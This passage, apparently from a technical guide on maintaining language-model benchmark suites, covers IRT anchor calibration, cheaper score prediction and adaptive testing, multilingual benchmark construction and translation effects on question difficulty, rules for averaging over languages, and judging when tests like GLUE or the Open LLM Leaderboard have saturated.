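| MMLU, 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The random method averages a model's results on randomly chosen questions. It nearly catches up as the number of questions grows, and on MMLU it is slightly ahead at 25 and 50 questions. We can learn little about any of the methods from the last row, because subjects such as abstract algebra have only 100 questions in total.

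By a rough calculation, the anchors reduce the number of questions needed to test each model by about half. For a model that scores 70%, a random sample of 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points, which corresponds to an average error of about 3.7 points. A random sample of 200 questions has an average error of about 2.6 points, which is within the range that fixed calibration reached with 100.

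That saving depends on having enough reference models. On MMLU, 25 were enough, but on the leaderboard datasets the method gave unstable results with 25 and became reliable only with about 100.

The experiments were also easier than real use. Habba and colleagues simulated the arrival of new datasets by putting existing ones in random order. Real maintainers often add a dataset because the newest models have mastered the old ones, so the new questions are harder than the anchors and the next models are stronger than the reference models. In addition, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that most of the leaderboard's thousands of models are adaptations of a few base models. A model is easier to predict when the reference group includes closely related models.

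### Models stronger than the reference models

Predicting a full score from a small sample was already common before *Growing Pains*. The best-known method is tinyBenchmarks, which Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a version that sorts items into 100 clusters by which models answered them correctly, then picks one anchor item from each cluster and weights it by the cluster's size. In a 1,000-item benchmark, the anchor from a cluster of 30 items counts for 3% of the estimated score. The method can also combine this weighted score with an IRT prediction.

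Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods of this kind on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, they chose the reference models and test models at random from the same group. In another, they used the weakest half as reference models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. These are the average errors, in percentage points, with 100 questions per model:

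| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined version | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Random sample with a corrected average | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The regression learns from the reference models how sample results relate to full-benchmark results. It works well for models similar to the reference models but is off by 12 points for stronger ones. For stronger models, the tinyBenchmarks method is also slightly worse than a plain average.

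The corrected average was the only method that still beat the plain average in the harder experiment. It uses predictions only to check whether the sample was unusually easy or hard:

estimate = sample score + (1 − n/N) × (predicted score on the other items − predicted score on the sample).

Suppose a model scores 60% on 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. A regression uses the reference models' answers to predict that it would score 65% on those 50 questions and 62% on the rest, so the sample is probably easier than the rest. The estimate for the whole benchmark is then 60 + 0.95 × (62 − 65), or about 57.2%. If the predictions are useless, the correction only adds noise and does not pull the estimate towards the reference models' scores.

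Zhang and colleagues also conclude that plain random sampling beats every other method when it uses twice as many questions, but their averages for similar models are closer to a tie. The best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.3 for a random sample of 100. With 100 questions, its error was 2.0, compared with 2.1 for a random sample of 200.

Better statistics improve predictions for models similar to the reference models but do not make them reliable for much stronger ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, chose informative questions that did not duplicate one another, then used a more flexible regression. With 30 or 50 reference models, this beat tinyBenchmarks on tests marked right or wrong. But it mostly selected questions of medium difficulty, and a much stronger model might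 answer all of them correctly. Bowyer and colleagues therefore advise against using these subsets for models far above or below the reference group.

Questions that no reference model can answer cause a related problem, because the data don't show how difficult they are. Krumdick and colleagues leave such questions out of the fit and predict that later models will fail them too. If a dataset had 400 such questions out of 1,000, no future model's predicted score could exceed 60%.

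### Faulty and exposed anchors

Errors in a fixed anchor persist as new datasets are added. If the reference models have seen some anchors in training, the next dataset looks harder than it is, as with any contaminated link. That dataset's anchors then carry the error into later datasets.

Testers look for such anchors by comparing groups of test-takers with the same overall ability. If older models answer an anchor correctly half the time and newer models of equal ability do so 80% of the time, something other than ability has made the item easier for the newer models. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review, describes a procedure that starts with a provisional set of anchors, removes the suspicious ones and repeats the analysis until the set stops changing. It also warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide changes in some items and create apparent changes in others. If most anchors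 have leaked, comparing them with one another may reveal nothing, so maintainers also need unpublished questions for comparison.

Alternatively, testers can let the anchors' parameters vary by fitting each period separately, then stretching and shifting the new scale to match the old one. Suppose the anchors' difficulties have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the old scale, but −0.5 and 0.8 in the new fit. Multiplying the new values by 1.25 and adding 0.625 aligns the two scales. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) uses a more elaborate version that matches the expected scores on the anchors and assumes only that the anchors are stable as a group. Errors in individual anchors can then cancel out, but the method does not correct for a leak that makes all the anchors easier.

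### Adaptive tests

A fixed set of anchors gives every model the same questions, including many that are far too easy or too hard for it. An adaptive test chooses each question according to the model's earlier answers. In the two-parameter model, an item's information about ability is

information = a² × p × (1 − p),

where a is the slope and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. An item with a 50% chance provides about five times as much information as one with a 95% chance and the same slope. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a slope of 2 and a 50% chance on every item, 25 items give a standard error of 0.2, and 100 give 0.1.

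*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, ATLAS, built for five benchmarks. It starts with an item of average difficulty. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next item at random from the five most informative ones left. It stops when the standard error is small enough, after 30 to 500 items. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, ATLAS needed an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600. Its accuracy estimates were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.4 for a random sample of 100 items. On TruthfulQA, a factual test, the error was 2.3 points with 48 items, compared with 2.1 for 100 random ones. ATLAS therefore mainly reduces the number of items needed.

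Li and colleagues calibrated the items using complete answers from more than 3,000 models, far more than most suites have. They also tested the method on ARC with models unlike those in the calibration. The average error in predicted accuracy rose from about 3.3 points to 4.4 when they held out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, and by about the same amount for models released later than the reference models. This is more encouraging than the regression results, but the later models were not necessarily stronger than every reference model.

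Adaptive tests expose each question to fewer models. In ATLAS, each question went to fewer than 12% of models, and two models' tests overlapped by only 11% to 23%. But a developer who runs the test many times can collect much of the question bank.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) presents a similar method for following a model during training. According to Li and colleagues, the method was calibrated on 102 models and gives a fixed number of questions. It is meant to address a known weakness of small tests. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can have scores further apart on a small test than on the full benchmark, so a developer might mistake noise for an improvement.

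Li and colleagues also checked how well the underlying statistical models fit the data. The tinyBenchmarks model, which estimates up to 15 abilities from the results of 395 language models, fit poorly on all five benchmarks. A poorly fitting model may still predict total scores reasonably well, but maintainers should not interpret the separate abilities it estimates as real skills.

### Predicting difficulty from the question's text

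Estimating the difficulty of new questions normally requires running reference models on them. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) tries to reduce this work by training a model to predict difficulty from a question's text, using 22 benchmarks and 183 language models.

*LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) extended the idea to several abilities and tested it on 11 HELM scenarios. The paper measured how well the method predicted which questions a given model would answer correctly, using AUC, the chance that a question the model got right has a higher predicted score than one it got wrong. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The method did well on new questions from the scenario it had learned from. On other scenarios, its AUC was much closer to 0.5, even at the 90th percentile across models, which the paper reported instead of the average. A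 new dataset is usually a new scenario, so the method is better suited to adding questions to an existing dataset than to adding a new dataset.

### A few abilities shared across benchmarks

Maintainers can run even fewer evaluations if results on one benchmark predict results on others. Krumdick and colleagues ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks and found that one general factor explained almost 70% of the variation. They then gave new models adaptively chosen questions from some of the tasks and predicted the models' scores on 112 other tasks. The average error was under 7 points after 16 questions and under 6 after 128. Reference models had already answered the questions in those 112 tasks, so maintainers would still need to run reference models on a new dataset to calibrate it.

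The number of questions can be a poor measure of an evaluation's cost. With GPT-4o, one set of table problems cost 60 times as much per question as MMLU's questions on world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore chose questions by dividing the expected information from each by the number of tokens it usually takes. This reduced the tokens needed for an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the cheapest questions worked much worse because many of them provided little information.

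An error of 7 points is acceptable for deciding which tests to run in full but too large for ranking the leading models. The study also mainly covered short tasks and excluded reasoning models from its main analysis, although a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no clear loss of accuracy.

These methods need results for individual questions, but BenchPress, introduced in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), uses only total scores. It adjusts each prediction for the model's overall strength, the benchmark's difficulty, and two patterns in how models' strengths vary between benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted it to a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the scores filled in. From a model's scores on five benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), it predicted the model's other scores with a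 median error of 3.9 points. For 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.8 points when it used five known scores for each model and otherwise only data from before that model's release.

Another difficulty is that the models in existing archives may have answered different questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) proposes a method that uses stored responses to compare models, even if the models answered none of the same questions.

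### Agent tasks

Agent benchmarks are expensive to run, so shortening them would save the most money, but many have too few tasks for anchors. The corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard has only 39 tasks, fewer than the 100 anchors that *Growing Pains* used for each dataset. Running a random 20 of the 39 tasks would cut the cost by about half. For an agent that completes 80% of the tasks, the estimate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, equivalent to more than two of the 39 tasks. Partial credit also complicates the calculation, because most of these IRT models are designed for answers marked right or wrong.

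BenchPress avoids the shortage of items because it works with total scores, and an error of 4.8 points is only about two tasks on a benchmark of this size. But it kept only benchmarks with results for at least eight models, so someone still has to run several models on a new benchmark before the method can predict anything. It also uses one standard setting per model, so a single prediction for GPT-5.4 cannot match both of its CORE-Bench scores from two scaffolds, which differed by more than 40 points.

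Running every task on fewer models is usually best for a small agent benchmark. If maintainers do fit a scale, they should treat each combination of model and scaffold as a separate test-taker.

### Admitting one new dataset

A suite with 400 models could add a dataset of 1,300 questions as follows. These numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that all the models are still available.

1. Choose 120 models that have already answered the old anchors. Spread them across the range of scores, limit the number from any one family and include the strongest recent models. Set 20 of them aside for checking, including several of the strongest.
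2. Test the old anchors for signs of exposure, and drop those on which newer models do unexpectedly well.
3. Run all 120 models on the full dataset under the suite's usual procedure.
4. Fit the new items to the answers of the 100 reference models, with the old anchors' parameters fixed. Keep questions that every model got right or wrong in the dataset, but do not use them as anchors. If no model could answer a large share of the questions, publish ordinary scores and postpone the calibration.
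5. Choose 100 new anchors by clustering.
6. Predict the scores of the 20 models set aside, using only their answers to the anchors, and compare the predictions with their full results. If the average error is more than 3 points, or the strongest models consistently score higher than predicted, do not use the anchors for published scores.
7. Run the other 280 models on the new anchors only, and label their scores as estimates. Run any model in full if its estimate puts it near the top.

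If no estimate requires a full run, the work adds up to:

| Purpose | Models | Questions each | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the new items | 100 | 1,300 | 130,000 |
| Checking the predictions | 20 | 1,300 | 26,000 |
| Estimating the remaining scores | 280 | 100 | 28,000 |
| Total | 400 | | 184,000 |

This saves 280 full model runs and 65% of the 520,000 answers. Models that are no longer available keep their old ability estimates but have no measured score on the new dataset.

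A random sample could reduce the number of answers further. Giving all 400 models the same 200 random questions would take only 80,000 answers, with an error similar to that of 100 anchors. Each later model would have to answer 200 questions instead of 100, so fixed calibration would require fewer answers overall only after another 1,040 models. Fixed calibration makes more sense if the reference models' answers already exist, or if the maintainers need the new items' difficulties for a long-term scale. If they only want approximate scores on one new dataset, the random sample is the better choice.

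## Adding languages

Adding one language can require a new version of every task. A suite with 20 tasks in 10 languages needs 200 test sets, and someone who reads its language well has to check each one. Maintainers can translate existing questions, ask speakers to write new ones, or gather datasets that local researchers have built.

| Approach | Main cost | What stays comparable | What is lost |
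|---|---|---|---|
| Translate existing questions | Translators and reviewers | The content and answer key, so a model's results in two languages can be compared question by question | Local knowledge and natural wording |
| Write new questions | Authors and annotators for every language | Different models in the same language | The same model in different languages |
| Gather local datasets | Finding, checking and converting the data | Different models on the same dataset | A uniform set of tasks, since most languages have few datasets |

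*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with test data in languages other than English. About 61% of the benchmarks had no translated content, and 13% used human translators. Most of the rest used machine translation. The paper estimated the total cost at more than $11 million, but it assumed $0.10 per example, far less than a professional would charge to translate a long exam question.

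### XTREME's 40 languages

Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) combined nine tasks in 40 languages from 12 families in *XTREME*. They started with the languages of the 100 largest Wikipedias and chose the 19 that appeared in at least three of their datasets. They then added 21 languages that came from less represented families and appeared in at least one dataset. *XTREME-R* (2021), which introduced the suite's successor, describes the aim as unifying a fragmented field.

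Few of the datasets covered all the languages. The task of finding names in text had data for all 40, but one of the question-answering tasks had data for only seven. Overall, XTREME had data for 160 of the 360 possible pairs of task and language, or 44%. A language could therefore be included in XTREME with data for only two or three tasks.

Hu and colleagues trained each model on English examples and then tested it in other languages. On average, the best model, XLM-R, scored 10 points lower in the other languages than in English on entailment, and 16 points lower on XQuAD, a question-answering test. Professional translators translated both test sets from English, so the content was the same in every language. Another test, TyDiQA, used different questions in each language. XLM-R did well on it in Finnish and Indonesian, but Hu and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia passages in those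 languages may have been simpler. They warn that scores in different languages are not directly comparable when the test sets differ.

To fill some of the gaps, they used machine translation to extend the entailment test and XQuAD to the remaining languages. They checked the results in languages that also had human translations, where machine translation lowered the score of one model, mBERT, by 3.0 points on XQuAD but raised it by 2.4 points on entailment. Maintainers therefore cannot correct for machine translation by adding a fixed number of points.

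### Global MMLU: translation errors and American questions

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, put all 14,042 MMLU questions into 42 languages, for a total of 589,764. The quality of the translations varies:

| Translation | Languages |
|---|---|
| Machine translation edited by paid professionals | 4 |
| Professional translation released by OpenAI | 10 |
| Machine translation partly edited by volunteers | 11 |
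| Machine translation only | 16 |

The paid professionals edited an average of 789 questions per language, or 38.5% of those reviewed. The volunteers edited an average of 362, or 17.7%. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the time and resources available. A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to qualify for the volunteer group, and 362 questions are less than 3% of the full test. Users of Global MMLU should therefore check how much of the test people have reviewed in a given language.

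Even a perfect translation of MMLU can test Yoruba speakers on American law. To find out how common such questions are, 200 annotators examined 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three people judging each one. They found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. This share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and mathematics. Among the questions with a cultural label, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and about three-quarters of those concerned the United States.

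The researchers then ranked 14 models separately on the culture-bound questions and on the others. Compared with the ranking on all 2,850 questions, the culture-bound ranking had an average of 5.7 rank changes per language and the other ranking had 3.4. They concluded that cultural content distorts rankings. However, the other questions make up 72% of the full sample, so their ranking was bound to be closer to the full one. The culture-bound set also has only 792 questions, more than half of them from the humanities. A fairer test would compare it with random sets of 792 questions from the same mix of subjects.

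Reporting the two groups separately, as Global MMLU recommends, is still sensible because a user in Nigeria may care about medical knowledge but not about American history. Global MMLU Lite allows this with about 1% of the full test's questions. It has 200 questions of each kind in each of 15 languages, or 6,000 in total.

Machine translation can also make a model look better than it is. Models generally scored higher on human translations than on machine translations in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much higher on machine translations in Yoruba. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated benchmark would overstate how well these models understand what Yoruba speakers write.

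Translating a leaked test may not make it new to the models. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that contamination in one language can carry over to another.

### Questions written in the language itself

Local exams are a common source of untranslated questions. CMMLU, for example, uses questions from Chinese exams, and INCLUDE has collected exam questions in 44 languages. To see whether such tests agree better with users' opinions, Wu and colleagues compared the rankings of 30 models on several benchmarks with their ranking on Chatbot Arena. These are the correlations for tests in Chinese:

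| Test | Source of the Chinese questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | Translation | 0.86 |
| ARC (school science) | Google Translate | 0.82 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exams | 0.68 |
| Global MMLU | Human translation | 0.49 |
| MMLU | Google Translate | 0.47 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that CMMLU did better than both translations of MMLU. But the machine-translated science test did better than CMMLU, so the subject of a test may matter as much as where its questions came from. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on thirty models. The 95% interval for Global MMLU's correlation of 0.49 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.72, so its lead of 0.01 over the machine translation means little. A stronger reason to write local questions is that a translated American test does not cover local law, history or school subjects.

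Writing new questions is a continuing expense. Fang and colleagues report that 45% of the 207,843 items in their Chinese suite were new, written between June 2024 and January 2026. These new items include questions from the 2025 university entrance exam.

Language models can reduce the cost by writing the questions. *MultiWikiQA* (2025) presents a reading test in more than 300 languages, for which Gemini 1.5 Pro generated questions about Wikipedia articles. It evaluated models on the 261 languages with enough data, and scores differed widely between languages. These differences are hard to interpret because the articles vary and Gemini may write worse questions in languages it handles less well. Some languages could also have as few as 128 test questions, which would give a standard error of up to 4.4 points if answers are marked right or wrong.

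### MMTEB: collecting from a community

In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) invited anyone to contribute tests for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Contributors earned points towards authorship of the paper, and the project gathered more than 500 tests in over 250 languages.

Contributors had to state each dataset's source, licence and dialects, and run two small multilingual models on each task. One of the main contributors reviewed each task, looking more closely if a score was close to guessing or nearly perfect, or if the two models scored about the same. When possible, reviewers consulted someone who knew the language before deciding. They could keep a task that failed these checks, since a score near guessing may only mean that the task is hard.

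Enevoldsen and colleagues built the main multilingual benchmark from an initial 550 tasks. They first removed machine translations, datasets with unclear licences and very specialised tasks, which left 343. They then repeatedly removed the task whose scores were easiest to predict from scores on the others, unless that would leave a language without any data in a task category. This and a final review reduced the benchmark to 132 tasks.

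The collection still has far more data for some languages than for others. English has 290 tasks, while smaller languages appear mostly in text classification and in matching sentences with their translations. Some human-translated datasets also reuse labels from the English originals, which may favour models trained on English or translated text. The points system also did not reward harder work, since a contributor earned as much for a dataset that was ready to use as for one that needed days of cleaning.

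### Suites for one language, and the lessons of LEPISZCZE

After GLUE became popular, researchers built similar suites for other languages, including CLUE for Chinese, FLUE for French, KLEJ for Polish and IndicNLPSuite for Indian languages. *This is the way* (Augustyniak, Tagowski and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 35 suites, which covered 31 of the 91 languages with at least 10 million speakers. English and Chinese suites had about 40 different tasks each, compared with about 10 for Polish and Romanian. Of the 71 tasks in the survey, 34 appeared in only one language, so nobody could use them to compare languages.

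Augustyniak and colleagues built a second Polish suite, LEPISZCZE, partly because nobody had added a dataset to KLEJ since its release in 2020 and some of KLEJ's task names were misleading. In its "named entity recognition" task, models predicted whether a passage contained a name, but most researchers use the term for marking where each name begins and ends. Its summarisation data tested whether a model could match a summary to a text, not whether it could write one.

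LEPISZCZE kept five datasets from KLEJ and added eight, including unfair contract clauses and political advertising. The gap between models varied widely across the new tasks. On the contract clauses, a multilingual model scored 84% and the strongest Polish model 87%, but on restoring missing punctuation, they scored 14% and 47%.

The first round of tests covered only five models, none larger than about 350 million parameters. It still took more than 6,000 runs and over 2,000 hours on a server with five graphics cards, because the team tried up to 100 training settings for each model and dataset. General-purpose models that need no training would avoid this expense. The team draws four lessons for other languages:

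- Calculate several metrics. Confusing "strongly negative" with "negative" is a smaller mistake than confusing it with "positive", but plain accuracy treats them the same.
- Consider closed datasets. LEPISZCZE includes transcripts of call-centre conversations that only project members can use, so outside developers are unlikely to have trained on them.
- Record how much computing each model needs.
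- Use an interface that researchers already know. The team put its data into Hugging Face's format so that users could add a model with a few lines of code.

Closed data is the most debatable of these because outsiders cannot check the labels or rerun the test. It works best if maintainers run every submitted model themselves and publish a sample of the items. The team also rejected some existing datasets because their labels seemed less consistent than the original papers claimed, a problem maintainers would find only by reading the data.

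Regional suites such as EuroEval combine several languages under common rules. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, reports that EuroEval covered 18 European languages by early 2026. EuroEval's Icelandic tests include local data on sentiment and grammar as well as machine translations of MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. A separate Icelandic leaderboard, run by Miðeind, uses a different machine translation of ARC-Challenge. Two scores called "ARC" can therefore come from differently worded questions, even in a language with few speakers.

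SEA-HELM, a suite for Southeast Asian languages, contains handmade tests of grammar and meaning, as well as translated tests of conversation and instruction-following that people have checked. AfroBench is a similar effort for African languages.

### Does a translated question keep its difficulty?

Maintainers can put several languages on one item response theory (IRT) scale only if at least some questions are equally difficult in each language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* with two sets of translated questions. They ran 102 models on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. They divided the MMLU questions into six subject areas, then fitted IRT models separately to each of the 42 combinations of language and subject and to each language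 version of MGSM.

They first measured how well the languages agreed on which questions were hardest, using Kendall's W. This is 1 if all the languages put the questions in the same order. The result was 0.54 for MGSM and between 0.51 and 0.66 for the MMLU subjects. For m languages, W can be converted into the average correlation between pairs of languages:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

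For MGSM this gives (11 × 0.544 − 1) / 10, or 0.50. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. The slopes, which show how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, had an average correlation of only about 0.10.

Dhar and colleagues also checked whether closely related languages had inflated the agreement. When they removed all the Indo-European languages, W rose slightly, from 0.544 to 0.560 on MGSM and from 0.592 to 0.606 on MMLU, so they concluded that related languages were not responsible. But W tends to be higher with fewer languages. The average correlation, calculated with the formula above, fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on MMLU, so related languages probably did contribute.

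They next looked for individual questions that had become unusually hard or easy in translation. To allow for differences between whole languages, they used the quarter of the questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. Suppose the anchors are one unit harder in Swahili than in English, and another question's difficulty rises from 0.5 to 3.0. One unit of that 2.5-unit increase applies to Swahili in general, and the other 1.5 units are specific to the question.

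By this test, 48% of the MGSM questions and 32% of the MMLU questions had shifted significantly from English. On MMLU, the share ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. The average shift on MGSM was 1.14 units, enough to reduce a model's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 24%.

The results do not clearly show which subjects are safest to translate. The order of difficulty was more stable in science and medicine than in other subjects, but science, technology and mathematics had the largest share of shifted questions (45%), and the humanities had the smallest (24%).

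Translation changed model rankings less than it changed question difficulties. In one experiment, the researchers chose half the questions according to their difficulty in one language, then compared the ranking of models on that half with the ranking on the full test in another language. The correlation was 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for MMLU. Choosing questions by their average accuracy worked equally well, so this result does not show that IRT is needed.

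Maintainers should therefore not copy difficulty estimates from English to another language. They can treat each translated question as a new item, estimate its difficulty from models' answers in that language, and link the languages only through questions that pass the test for shifts. Both datasets in the study were translations from English, and every model had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so maintainers should repeat the check with the models they want to rank.

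Even a careful link between languages cannot separate translation difficulty from model ability. If clumsy translation made every Swahili question one unit harder, models would give the same answers as if they were all one unit weaker in Swahili. Maintainers could investigate by giving the English and Swahili versions to people equally fluent in both languages. Without such evidence, they can use the scale to compare two models in Swahili, but not to measure how much worse a model is in Swahili than in English.

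### Token limits and automatic graders

Using the same token limit for every language can put some at a disadvantage, because models split their text into more tokens and so have less room for an answer. In Verma's experiment, cutting the limit from 512 to 256 tokens lowered a model's score by about 40 points, so scores could drop by a similar amount at a limit of 512 in a language that needed twice as many tokens for the same reasoning. Maintainers should check the share of answers cut off in each language and raise the limit if necessary. Tokenisation may also affect how well a model learns a language. Hu and colleagues suggest it as one possible reason for low scores in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, but they did not test this separately.

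Automatic graders are another possible source of error. Wu and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge may be less reliable in languages it knows poorly, although they did not measure the effect. Fang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades in their Chinese suite and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Good agreement in Chinese is little evidence of how well a grader works in Yoruba, so each new language needs its own sample of human-graded answers. Until maintainers have that sample, they can use tasks that software can grade by exact rules, as Fang and colleagues do for 68% of their tasks.

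### Averaging over languages

A multilingual suite also needs a rule for combining languages. Suppose three models have these scores in languages with 800 million, 150 million and 50 million speakers:

| | 800 million | 150 million | 50 million | Equal weights | Weighted by speakers | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 40 | 66.7 | **84.5** | 40 |
| Model B | 80 | 75 | 60 | **71.7** | 78.3 | 60 |
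| Model C | 70 | 68 | 66 | 68.0 | 69.5 | **66** |

Each rule ranks a different model first. Weighting languages by their number of speakers suits a company that wants to serve as many people as possible, but the smallest language counts for just 5% of the total. Equal weights give a speaker of the smallest language 16 times as much influence as a speaker of the largest. Ranking models by their score in their worst language suits a public service that must work acceptably for everyone.

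The worst score is also the most sensitive to a bad translation or an unlucky sample. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of 40 languages, and each test has 250 questions. The standard error in each language is 2.9 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 40 scores will be about 64% on average, by chance alone. Adding more languages would lower it further. Maintainers who use this rule should publish the margin of error and compare only scores from the same set of languages.

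Some suites unintentionally weight languages unequally by averaging scores over all tasks. A language with 20 tasks then counts 20 times as much as a language with one, so the languages with the most existing datasets dominate the average. Averaging the tasks within each language first avoids this, but a language with one small dataset then counts as much as a language with many datasets.

MMTEB's results show how much the choice can matter. GritLM-7B averaged 63.0 on its European benchmark, slightly above the 62.2 of the much smaller multilingual-e5-large-instruct. The smaller model led by 70.2 to 60.2 on the benchmark for Indian languages. GritLM would rank above the smaller model in a combined average only if the European benchmark had more than about 93% of the weight.

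A general suite can reasonably default to weighting a fixed group of languages equally, as long as it reports each language's score next to the average. Maintainers can choose the group from several language families so that closely related languages do not dominate the average. When they add a language, they should report it separately at first and include it in the average only in a new version of the suite. Otherwise, a hard new language, like a hard new benchmark, would lower the average and make comparisons with older averages misleading.

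## Deciding when to revise or retire a test

Maintainers also have to keep checking the tests already in a suite. A test loses its value when the best models all score near its ceiling (saturation) or when its questions appear in training data (contamination). Faulty questions make both problems harder to recognise. Maintainers can repair the test, replace it or retire it, and their choice affects which old scores readers can still use.

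### How models overtook GLUE

The best average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at its launch in 2018 to 83.9 on 24 May 2019. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated human performance at 87.1, and by early July 2019 a new system had reached 88.4. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gave this shrinking room for improvement as the reason for building a harder successor.

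Scoring above the human baseline of 87.1 on GLUE did not show that models understood English better than people do. Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers saw 20 examples of each task. BERT trained on 364,000 examples of the question-matching task, where it beat the crowdworkers by more than 12 points. On grammar judgments, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, but linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. On GLUE's separate diagnostic set of entailment examples, the best models reached a correlation of 0.42 with the correct labels, compared with 0.80 for people.

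Models therefore saturated GLUE before they had mastered language understanding. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues kept GLUE's diagnostic set and the two GLUE tasks that were hardest for models. They converted one of these tasks, the pronoun puzzles, to a new format. The other, an entailment task called RTE, kept its data and format, so it was the only one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks on which readers could directly compare old and new results.

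SuperGLUE's human baselines have weaknesses too. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), some used the majority vote of five workers on 100 test items per task. At a score of 95%, the standard error on 100 items is 2.2 points, so a model that scores a point or two above the baseline may not be better than people.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard changes its tests and closes

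Hugging Face created the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 after its staff found published results nearly impossible to reproduce. Its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues) explains that developers published scores without code and often used prompts that favoured their own models. A year later, according to the post, about 300,000 people a month were using the leaderboard.

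In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard. The new ones were IFEval (following instructions), MuSR (reasoning about long stories), GPQA, MATH, BBH (hard tasks from BIG-bench) and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The main reason, according to the title of the post, was that scores had stopped rising. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the change, adds that models were approaching human scores on the old tests and that the new ones were meant to be harder to game. The new leaderboard ranked models very differently. Since the two versions had no test in common, readers could not tell from the scores alone how much of a model's change in rank came from the choice of tasks.

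The second version of the leaderboard lasted about nine months. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw posted on Hugging Face's site that it was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended alternatives such as Chatbot Arena, but did not give saturation as a reason. Limited computing capacity may have contributed. When asked in a thread that T145 started why the very large DeepSeek-V3 was missing, the maintainers replied that their computing cluster was full and evaluations were running slowly. By the end, they had evaluated more than 11,000 models. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as archived.

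### A formula for saturation

Maintainers often judge saturation by looking at a chart. Akhtar and colleagues propose a number, which they calculate from the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a test with n items:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²).

R is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error. If the gap is small compared with its standard error, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, so a test with 1,000 items counts as if it had only about 32. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest ones would otherwise almost never count as saturated. They rate an index below 0.01 as very low, up to 0.3 as low, up to 0.7 as moderate, up to 0.9 as high, and above 0.9 as very high.

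Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 90%. The two variances add up to 0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.1636.

| | Default (α = 0.5) | Full test size (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.2 points | 1.3 points |
| R | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| Saturation index | 0.93 (very high) | 0.09 (low) |

The same scores can therefore give opposite verdicts, and both are hard to defend. The default greatly exaggerates the noise. With the full test size, the word "low" is misleading because the models are only 2 points apart, while the usual 95% standard requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, or 2.5 points here. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of 0.02, so most of the "low" range covers tests that cannot reliably separate the first model from the fifth.

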